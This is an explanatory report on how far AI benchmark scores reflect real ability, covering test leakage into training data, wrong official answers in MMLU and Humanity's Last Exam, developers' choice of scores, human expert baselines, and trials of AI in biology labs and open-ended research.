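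Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's public training data for rewritten test questions. One of the tests was MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, one of which asks for a function that turns a list containing other lists into a single plain list. The training data contained a differently written program that does the same thing.

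The researchers searched for such pairs in all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and looked for training examples whose numbers were close to those of a test question. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question.

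Every MBPP exercise had at least one equivalent in Olmo's training data, as did 76% of a set of problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Standard filters, used together, removed only 11% of the Codeforces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP ones. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was also in the training data word for word. Olmo's developers have since fixed that error.

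Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by training small models on 10,000 examples, with and without leaked questions. They used MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, because they had found no equivalents of it in the Olmo data they searched.

1. They split 250 MuSR problems into two halves.
2. They wrote four variations of each problem in the first half, 500 in all.
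3. They replaced 500 of the 10,000 ordinary training examples with these variations.
4. They trained one copy of each model on the ordinary examples and another on the mixture, then tested both on all 250 original problems.

After ten passes through the data, these were the advantages of the models that had trained on the variations:

| Model | Problems with variations in training | Other MuSR problems |
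|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The models therefore improved by about 10 points even on problems that had no variants in the training data. Checking whether a particular question leaked would not detect this gain.

These gains probably overstate the usual effect. The researchers chose four variations per problem to match the rate they had found for MBPP, but half of one small benchmark then took up 5% of the training examples, so 20 such sets would fill the entire training set. In real data, leakage takes up less space because one simple programming example can be equivalent to several MBPP exercises. For Olmo 3, part of the 11.4-point advantage also came from the model without leaked questions getting worse during training. However, frontier developers deliberately generate many rewritten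 examples, so their data may contain more equivalents of benchmark questions than Olmo's.

The experiments do not show how much of the gain is real skill. Olmo 3's score did not improve on a different set of detective stories, but it was close to chance before and after, so that test could easily have missed an improvement. Training on MBPP equivalents raised the score on another programming test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that benchmark gains are illusory.

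Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tried to detect leakage without access to training data. They had a model rewrite a question several times, each time removing some information and adding irrelevant details, and then answer using only the rewritten versions. The model sometimes did better than when it received a single faithful copy, which the researchers attribute to the rewritten versions triggering memories of the test.

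This is weak evidence of leakage, because several rewritten versions of a question give the model more to work with than one copy does, and the model may partly solve the problem while rewriting it. The test also used only 100 questions, so random variation of several points is normal.

### Wrong official answers in MMLU

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. The faults include unclear questions or options, no correct option, several correct options, and a wrong official answer.

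Many of the errors came from copying questions off the web. In college chemistry, for example, software split some long questions in the wrong place, so part of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared. Other errors have no obvious cause. In one logic question's answer key, a formula is correct but the same formula without its unnecessary brackets is wrong. Some law questions don't specify American law, although they are about it.

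Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions checked. When only the sound questions were counted, GPT-4o's virology score rose from 60% to 91%, and Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to first. Some of the other comparisons probably also reflect a change in testing conditions. For example, GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, and removing a few faulty questions could not have caused so large a drop.

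In professional law and formal logic, models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the official answers, since knowledge alone wouldn't lead them to a wrong answer. But a model could also give the official answer to some faulty questions without having seen them before, for example by assuming that American law applies.

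### How wrong answers affect a trend

Wrong official answers lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. For a test where a share e of the official answers is wrong,

expected score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Here a is the model's true accuracy, and m is the chance that it picks the same wrong option as the official answer. On a four-option test, m is (1 − a) ÷ 3 if the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. With 6.5% of the official answers wrong, this gives:

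| True accuracy | Expected score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43.3% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 88.9% | 6.1 |
| 99% | 92.6% | 6.4 |

A true rise from 45% to 95% would therefore look like a rise of 46 points instead of 50. Wrong official answers make long-term progress look slightly slower than it was.

Near the ceiling, faulty questions distort the share of errors removed much more. A model whose true accuracy rises from 95% to 99% makes 80% fewer mistakes, but its measured error rate falls only by a third, from 11.1% to 7.4%. If a strong model lost the mark on every question that Gema and colleagues found faulty, MMLU's real ceiling would be about 93.5%. Then o1 made about three-quarters fewer avoidable errors than GPT-4, and o3, which scored about 93%, made almost none. The actual ceiling is probably a little higher, because models can still get some unclear questions right.

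### Wrong official answers in harder exams

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. It checked them using its own software and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

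The exam's creators then checked the answers themselves and revised their paper. They found an error rate of 18% in a similar group of subjects, or 25% under a stricter way of counting disagreements. The rate therefore depends partly on how one treats questions on which experts disagree. A published paper that contradicts one of the exam's answers can also be wrong.

The way the organisers selected questions probably raised the error rate. They kept questions that leading models failed, and a correct answer counts as a failure when the official answer is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, but it keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21%. Human reviewers could have caught many of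 these, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

Most of the exam's questions need a written answer, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong official answer by luck. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that scores 38% overall got about 45% of the other questions right. The errors lowered earlier scores by the same proportion, so they don't make the models' improvement look faster than it was.

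GPQA seems to have fewer errors. Margondai and colleagues cite an Epoch AI audit that found the large majority of the Diamond questions valid. Recent scores also suggest that few official answers are wrong. A model that scores 96.4% agrees with the official answer on 191 of the 198 questions. If about 20 of the official answers (10%) were wrong, the model would have had to choose the same wrong answer on at least 13 of those questions. That is unlikely unless it had memorised the answers or shared the question writers' misconceptions.

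### Guessing from the options

Multiple-choice options can give away an answer, as SWAG's endings did to BERT.

Random guessing makes progress on MMLU look smaller than it was, because weaker models guess on more questions. Corrected for guessing, GPT-3's score implies that it could answer about 25% of the questions without guessing, and GPT-4's implies 82%. That is a rise of 57 points, compared with 42.5 in the uncorrected scores.

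GPT-4 may also have been better at ruling out implausible options. If it could always narrow an unfamiliar question down to two options, while GPT-3 could rule out none, GPT-4 would have answered 73% of the questions without guessing, still 48 points more than GPT-3. Elimination could therefore explain part of GPT-4's score but not most of the improvement.

MMLU-CF gives some evidence of how much models rely on the answer options. It replaced the correct option with "None of the other choices" in about one-eighth of its questions, and a wrong option in about three-eighths. A model that simply picks the most plausible remaining answer gets the question wrong when the correct option has been replaced. Adding "None of the other choices" lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.5 points.

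That drop may not come from guessing alone, because the change also makes some questions harder for people who know the subject. The change can also introduce faults. One published question about what a diode can do counts "demodulator" as correct but "rectifier" as wrong, although rectifying current is a diode's best-known use.

Whatever the cause, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B lost almost the same amount, 4.6 and 4.7 points. Relying on the answer options therefore seems to have raised all three models' scores about equally and not to have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

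Answer matching removes the options, so a model can't find clues in them. The model writes its own answer, and a second model compares it with the official one, as on SimpleQA. The mock AIME has no options either, and guessing is nearly useless because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Clues in answer options therefore can't explain the very large improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on that test.

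### Do developers exaggerate their scores?

Epoch AI's comparison of published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results found no significant difference for any of the eight leading models it covered. The individual results reveal a little more:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
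| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

The Mistral figure came from an outside tester because the company had not published its own. Published scores were higher in six of the other seven cases, and averaged 1.1 points higher across all seven. The difference may reflect slightly more favourable settings or chance, but it is tiny compared with the rise in GPQA scores since 2023.

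Epoch AI also found no sign that developers had reported the most common of many answers as if it were a single attempt. But the comparison covered only one benchmark, so it would have missed exaggerated scores on less prominent tests. Larger differences do occur, as with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Choosing the tests and training for them

A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model from July 2026, compares it with GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. According to Kaliaperumal, Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 9 of the 23 benchmarks with scores for both models and lost on 14. But on ten tests of professional work and multi-step tasks, it won seven. OpenAI published all the results, but publishing only those ten would have made Luna look better overall.

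Choosing between versions of a model has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions, and their scores on a test vary by luck with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 3 points above the average. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the score will be too high even though nobody leaked a question or misreported a number.

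Developers can also train models for a particular kind of test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, almost four times the previous record. Yet on Witness, an independent puzzle test, its score did not differ significantly from those of two other models. Kaliaperumal thinks training on similar puzzles may explain the difference. Such training can teach a real skill, but a narrower one than readers might infer from the record.

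In Zhang and colleagues' study, the clearest signs of tuning came from little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard that included GSM8K. Many of these did substantially worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. Their developers may have trained on similar questions or kept the versions that scored best.

### Could these effects explain the rise?

Counting the whole difference between MMLU and MMLU-CF scores as inflation lowers GPT-4o's score from 88.0% to 73.4%. If GPT-3's score stays at 43.9%, the gain shrinks from 44 points to 29.5, so two-thirds of it remains. This deliberately harsh estimate is too pessimistic, because GPT-3 would almost certainly have scored lower on MMLU-CF, the harder test, too.

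It is less certain how much leakage raised GPQA scores, because none of these studies compared its questions with a matched set of new ones. The largest gain in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments was 22 points, for a small model trained almost entirely on MuSR problems or variations of them. If leakage had raised GPT-5.2's GPQA score of 92% by that much, the model would still have scored 31 points higher than GPT-4 without it. Leakage may have a different effect on other models and tests, but it would have to add 53 points on GPQA to account for the whole rise.

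New competition problems provide a separate check. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, but people had to translate the problems into formal language and the computation took days. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 and worked in ordinary language within the human time limit. Margondai and colleagues give this result particular weight because the problems were new and the score was officially certified. The result is good evidence of progress in mathematics, though it doesn't test scientific knowledge.

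Leaked and faulty questions matter most when the difference between scores is small. On MMLU, progress after GPT-4 is almost impossible to measure because the remaining gains are no larger than the possible effects of leakage and wrong answer keys. On simple programming tests such as MBPP, reworded copies of the questions are so common that a high score is weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar tasks. The rise in GPQA scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is large enough to remain after correcting for these problems, but much of the 6-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 could come from leakage, tuning or luck.

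## Does outscoring experts mean that a model can do a scientist's work?

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it wrote that the model exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. Leaked or faulty questions can't explain that result, and GPT-5.2 later scored about 15 points higher. But scientists also choose problems, run experiments and decide what the results mean. When researchers tested models on those parts of the work, the models were much less successful than their exam scores would suggest.

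### What does "PhD-level" mean?

The phrase describes the people who write and answer the questions. Universities award a PhD for original research, which GPQA doesn't require. OpenAI made a similar point when it announced o1, warning that the model was better only at "solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

There are several human scores for GPQA:

| People tested | Score |
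|---|---|
| Skilled people from outside the field, with web access | 34% |
| Experts in the question's own field | 65% |
| Experts with PhDs, recruited by OpenAI for the Diamond questions | just under 70% |
| GPQA's original experts, ignoring mistakes they later recognised as their own | 74% |

The OpenAI figure comes from a press report reposted by Human Progress, *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, and the 74% comes from Margondai and colleagues. Artificial Analysis quotes the 65% and 34% beside its Diamond results, but Margondai and colleagues give the 65% for GPQA in general, so that figure may not describe the Diamond questions.

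Models overtook experts at about the same time whichever expert score is used. The preview version of o1 scored 73.3%, higher than two of the three expert scores. The full version, released three months later, scored 77.3%, higher than all three.

o1's lead was uneven, however. It scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, so its chemistry score was below the overall average of OpenAI's experts. A proper comparison would need the experts' scores by subject too, because the chemists may also have found their questions harder.

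The human scores differ partly because different people took the tests, but they also depend on how carefully people worked. GPQA's experts would have scored 9 points higher without the mistakes they later recognised. More time or a larger reward for correct answers might have prevented some of those mistakes.

The way questions are selected can also inflate expert scores. Suppose a test's creators keep only the questions that two expert checkers both answered correctly, since disagreement may indicate a faulty question. Those checkers will then score 100% on the final test, while equally good experts who see it for the first time will score lower.

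The 65% is also an expert score on questions in the expert's own subject, so one scientist would score lower on the whole test. If a third of the questions came from each subject, a typical chemist would score 65% on chemistry and an outsider's 34% on each of the other two, or about (65 + 34 + 34) ÷ 3 = 44% overall. No single person is likely to match the breadth of a model that scores 92%, but in practice a chemist can ask a physicist for help with a physics problem.

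### MMLU's imaginary expert

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated MMLU's "expert level" of 89.8% from 95th-percentile exam scores and educated guesses. On the US medical licensing exams, for example, a test-taker needed a score of around 87% to do better than 95% of the others.

The resulting "expert" would have to be near the top in law, medicine, physics and dozens of other subjects at once. The standard is also stricter than GPQA's, because the 87% on the medical exams is a 95th-percentile score, while the 65% on GPQA is an average over experts.

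o1 and o3 scored only about 2 and 3 points above 89.8%. Because part of that figure is guesswork, such small margins can't establish that either model outperformed experts on MMLU.

### What does a fair comparison need?

A human baseline is the score of a described group of people on the same questions under stated conditions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should report about one. They wrote their standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts, but most of it applies to any science benchmark. A report should state:

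- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's
- how much time they had, what resources they could use and what motivated them to do well

Small groups of experts give imprecise averages. In an invented example from the standard, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would be 8 points ahead of their average but still within that interval.

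Test conditions can matter even more. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists and could not use a search engine or consult colleagues, as they could have in a hospital. The result is a poor guide to how the system compares with doctors in ordinary practice.

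Whether AI outscores experts can depend on the time limit. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

*PaperBench* (2025) found a similar reversal when comparing o1 with human participants at replicating AI research papers. The model was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after an hour. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours.

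Access to AI can also distort a human baseline. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the people who attempted RE-Bench could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than unaided experts would have achieved.

The right group of people to compare with the model depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the model. This sample would suit a claim about people in general, but it would set a very low baseline on GPQA, where even skilled people from outside the field scored 34% with web access.

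*TasteVal* (2026) shows how much work it takes to build a strong expert baseline. It tests "research taste", roughly the judgement needed to choose good experiments. Its experts were 24 researchers with direct experience of the problems, each paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing power, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems being compared, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline, which is a higher bar than the average that GPQA uses.

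### What a set question leaves out

Even a fair comparison on GPQA would cover only part of a scientist's work. Someone else has already decided that each question is worth asking, supplied the relevant details, made sure that it has an answer and listed that answer among four options.

Suppose a biologist's cells keep dying. A test question might describe the conditions and ask which process killed the cells, but in the lab the biologist doesn't know which conditions are relevant. The cells may be contaminated, the nutrient solution may be wrong, or an earlier cell count may have been wrong. The biologist must decide what to check first, do the check properly and judge whether an ambiguous result settles the matter. It may also be better to drop the experiment and study something else.

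Noticing mistakes matters much more in research than on a test. A wrong answer on GPQA loses one mark and doesn't affect the next question, while an early mistake in a research project can ruin everything that depends on it. A model that got each step right 92% of the time and never corrected itself would finish ten steps with no mistakes left only about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). If it caught and fixed half its mistakes, that would rise to about 66% (0.96¹⁰). Steps in real projects are not independent or equally hard, but the calculation illustrates why a high exam score may not carry over to long tasks.

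### Does a test measure what its name promises?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence for the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates a benchmark into an ability, a task and a scoring rule. For GSM8K, these are multi-step mathematical reasoning, answering school word problems, and an exact match with the official answer. A benchmark can be weak in any of these parts, even if every official answer is correct.

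To find out how common such weaknesses are, they reviewed benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing:

1. They collected 46,114 articles, the oldest from 2018 and the newest from 2024.
2. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models reduced these to 2,189.
3. GPT-4o mini screened those articles and kept 522.
4. A team of 29 experts checked the 522, kept 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

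Almost all of the 445 articles had a weakness in at least one area. About 78% defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 32% compared models with people. Only 53% gave any evidence that their benchmark measured the right thing.

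The exact percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two experts independently reviewed the same 46 articles, they agreed only moderately. The sample also stops in 2024, so it doesn't include the newest tests. Still, only very large errors would change the main finding, that benchmarks rarely use real work.

Students take the AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's high score may not predict how well it handles the same kind of problem with larger numbers.

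Researchers can check construct validity by comparing scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two requirements. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely with each other than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If several mathematics benchmarks ranked models in unrelated orders, they could not all be measuring mathematical reasoning.

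GPQA validly measures how well a model answers difficult science questions, but the evidence that it measures the ability to do research is much weaker. If it measured research ability well, models that score higher on it should usually do better on research problems too. GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5 on GPQA but did no better on FrontierScience's Research questions, though a single pair of models isn't conclusive evidence.

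### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers can test the practical value of a model's knowledge by giving the model to people who need that knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

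The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks, starting with measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Staff gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions on method. Other staff, who did not know which group a participant was in, judged the results.

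| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully (regular attenders only) | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Access to AI therefore did not help participants complete the central tasks, the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. Five people completed them in one group and four in the other. The AI group did better at growing cells, but if AI had no effect, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The advantage was less likely to be chance among people who attended regularly, but leaving out the others makes the two groups less comparable.

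The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group to finish the central tasks, but under 7% did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a substantial one.

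The results for partial progress were more encouraging. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and its members succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

Several of the available models scored well above GPQA's experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored about 85% on the Diamond questions. Hong and colleagues suggest why this knowledge did not help more. Benchmark questions come from experts who know the right terms and which details to include. A novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

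The AI group might have done better if they had used the models more effectively. About 40% of them never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone was probably not enough to improve results.

The trial measured how much models help beginners, not whether a model could plan the work itself or assist a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues point to other studies in which AI systems did speed up the work of trained researchers. The trial's results also apply only to models from mid-2025.

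### Agents with an unanswered research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested models on research more directly. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how language models take on different personas, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for analysing tables was built to handle. Because neither paper was public, an agent could not have seen or looked up the findings.

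They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded each paper on the usual scale, from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"). The personas paper got 2 and the other got 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. This was better than expected. Before the study, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 of their collaborators, and 9 of the 11 who answered a question about likely failures predicted that the agents would run into errors they could not fix.

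The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other study, the agent tried six signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal was available, a conclusion that one of the paper's original authors called "a huge leap".

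The agents were better at finding mistakes than at responding to them. When a late experiment seemed to reverse the second agent's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, objected that the failure of six signals didn't prove that no signal would work. It never recommended accepting either paper in any round of revision. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to run better experiments or change their approach. They also gave too much weight to the one outside AI reviewing tool that had recommended acceptance.

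This does not prove that AI reviewers are good judges of research. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. But if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use those judgements to train better research agents.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A single rejection would therefore mean little, but these papers got scores at the very bottom of the scale, for specific faults that AI reviewers had also noticed. A different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways in a further run on one of the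 questions.

The study also lacks a human baseline with the same time limit. The original researchers worked on their questions for months, and a person given only six days might have failed too. But lack of time was probably not the agents' main problem, because they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

### AI contributions and who checked them

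AI systems have already produced some research results, and the strength of the evidence depends on who checked them. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples, nearly all from AI research itself:

| System | Reported contribution | How people or software checked it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 (2025) | Three machine-learning papers | Reviewers at a conference workshop, who did not know the authors, scored one above the acceptance threshold |
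| Zochi (2025) | A paper on language processing | Its developer reported acceptance by a leading conference; people helped prepare the paper and answer reviewers |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Better solutions to mathematical and computing problems | Software scored each solution |
| Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher (2026) | A better way to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision | Software measured the trained model's performance |
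| NanoGPT Speedrun agents (2026) | Faster training of a small language model | Software measured speed and quality |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Help with the later training of a smaller OpenAI model, saving researchers several weeks | OpenAI's own statement |

The claim about GPT-5.6 Sol has the weakest support. OpenAI advertised the contribution in July 2026, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, does not mention the contribution.

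Automatic scores are much harder to dispute. If a new training method reaches the same quality in less time, anyone with the code can repeat the measurement. But the score doesn't show whether the idea is new or useful elsewhere, and a person has to choose the target in advance. Tasks with automatic scores suit agents well because agents can try hundreds of variations and keep whatever scores best. That method doesn't let them choose a research question or recognise a dead end.

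Peer review covers more of what makes research good, but acceptances can mislead. Because papers are cheap to generate, a developer could submit many and announce only the one that succeeds. The AI Scientist-v2 result is more informative in this respect because its developers disclosed that they had submitted three papers. They had also agreed beforehand to withdraw any that were accepted.

Unsolved mathematics problems can avoid some of these difficulties. Epoch AI has built a benchmark from problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions software can check. A correct answer would be a new result, and confirming it wouldn't require trusting the developer. People still choose the problems, however, and the benchmark excludes questions whose answers software can't check.

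### Do scores run ahead of practical ability, or measure something else?

Exam scores may be an early sign of practical ability. On this view, models first learn to answer questions about a subject, then start doing useful work some years later as they become more reliable and people learn how to use them. Margondai and colleagues found that once models started to approach expert scores on a test, they often went from well below to above them in one or two years. Practical skills have improved too. In 2025, *PaperBench* found that o1 made little progress after its first hour of work. In 2026, agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study kept running and repairing experiments for days. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

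OpenAI's GDPval tests models on realistic work products from 44 occupations. Professionals rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than an expert's in just under half of the tasks, about three times the rate for the 2024 models.

The other reading is that the exams measure a different ability from the one research needs, so higher scores don't necessarily lead to better research. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed because they accepted weak evidence and persisted with poor plans, not because they lacked knowledge. Exams such as GPQA hardly test for these faults. Physical skill is also separate from what the exams measure. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Laboratory work often requires finer movements than those tasks do.

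If practical ability simply lags behind test scores, later models should do better in a repeat of the biology trial or the research study, even if developers have not trained them specifically for that work. If practical ability is separate from what the tests measure, progress should depend on whether developers find a way to train judgement, for which they have no answer key. GPQA can no longer help distinguish between these explanations, because its scores have almost no room to rise.

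The results so far fit the first reading better for engineering and the second better for judgement, although the evidence on judgement comes mostly from two research questions. o1 outscored OpenAI's experts on GPQA in September 2024, but in mid-2026 agents built on much stronger models still could not produce a publishable machine-learning paper. If the ability to do open-ended research lags behind exam scores, the delay is at least about two years.

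## Did forecasters foresee the pace?

Forecasts written down beforehand, with a date, a number and a range of uncertainty, are a better guide to what people expected than hindsight, which makes a rise in scores seem predictable. In 2021, forecasters badly underestimated how fast language models would improve on MMLU and on MATH, a test of competition math problems. Later forecasts of benchmark scores were much more accurate, but forecasts of what AI would do outside the tests have been less accurate.

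### The 2021 Hypermind contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. His student Dan Hendrycks had led the work on MMLU and MATH. For each benchmark, participants gave a probability distribution for the best score any model would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

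Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023) compares the first forecasts with the results. On MMLU, the central forecast for June 2022 was 57%, but DeepMind's Chinchilla model scored 67.5%, above the combined forecast's 90% probability range. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had passed 57% in December 2021, little more than two months after the forecasting contest closed.

The miss on MATH was larger. The forecasters expected about 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but Google's Minerva model scored 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. However, Google published the result only one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the question had closed two days earlier.

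Weak incentives and software limits may explain part of these misses. The prizes averaged about $20 per participant for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. One participant later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range if the software had allowed a wider one. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a MATH forecast without such limits. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

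The contest also covered two computer vision tests, on which the forecasts were more accurate. On video recognition, the best system scored 75.3%, compared with a forecast of 73.0%. On recognising images altered to fool the software, the best system scored 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.

Steinhardt had not foreseen the pace either. In 2021 he was surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% on MATH by 2025. He suspected most of his colleagues would have guessed even lower, but hardly any had recorded a forecast.

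### The second attempt

In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) explains how he reached his figure for MMLU:

1. Minerva was much better than Chinchilla at science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model with the strengths of both would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points and score 74.2%.
2. The record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. Three-quarters of that pace for a year would add 10.8 points, giving 85%.
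3. A list of likely technical improvements suggested only about 5 more points, giving 79%.
4. He chose 83%, then lowered it to 82% because he saw an 18% chance that no new leading language model would appear.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, had similar figures.

| | MMLU, June 2023 | MATH, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind's median | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Steinhardt's median | 82% | 73% |
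| Metaculus's median | Close to Steinhardt's | 74% |
| Result | 86.4% | 69.6% |

GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MATH result was at the 41st, so neither greatly surprised him. The MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's distribution. Hypermind's median was below the 74.2% that Steinhardt expected from combining two existing models, even though its forecasts stayed open for a month after he published his reasoning.

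Hypermind's forecast for 2022 was 10 percentage points too low, and Steinhardt's for 2023 was 4 points too low. Percentage points exaggerate the improvement because scores were closer to the ceiling in 2023. In chance-corrected odds, the result was 1.7 times the forecast in 2022 and 1.4 times in 2023.

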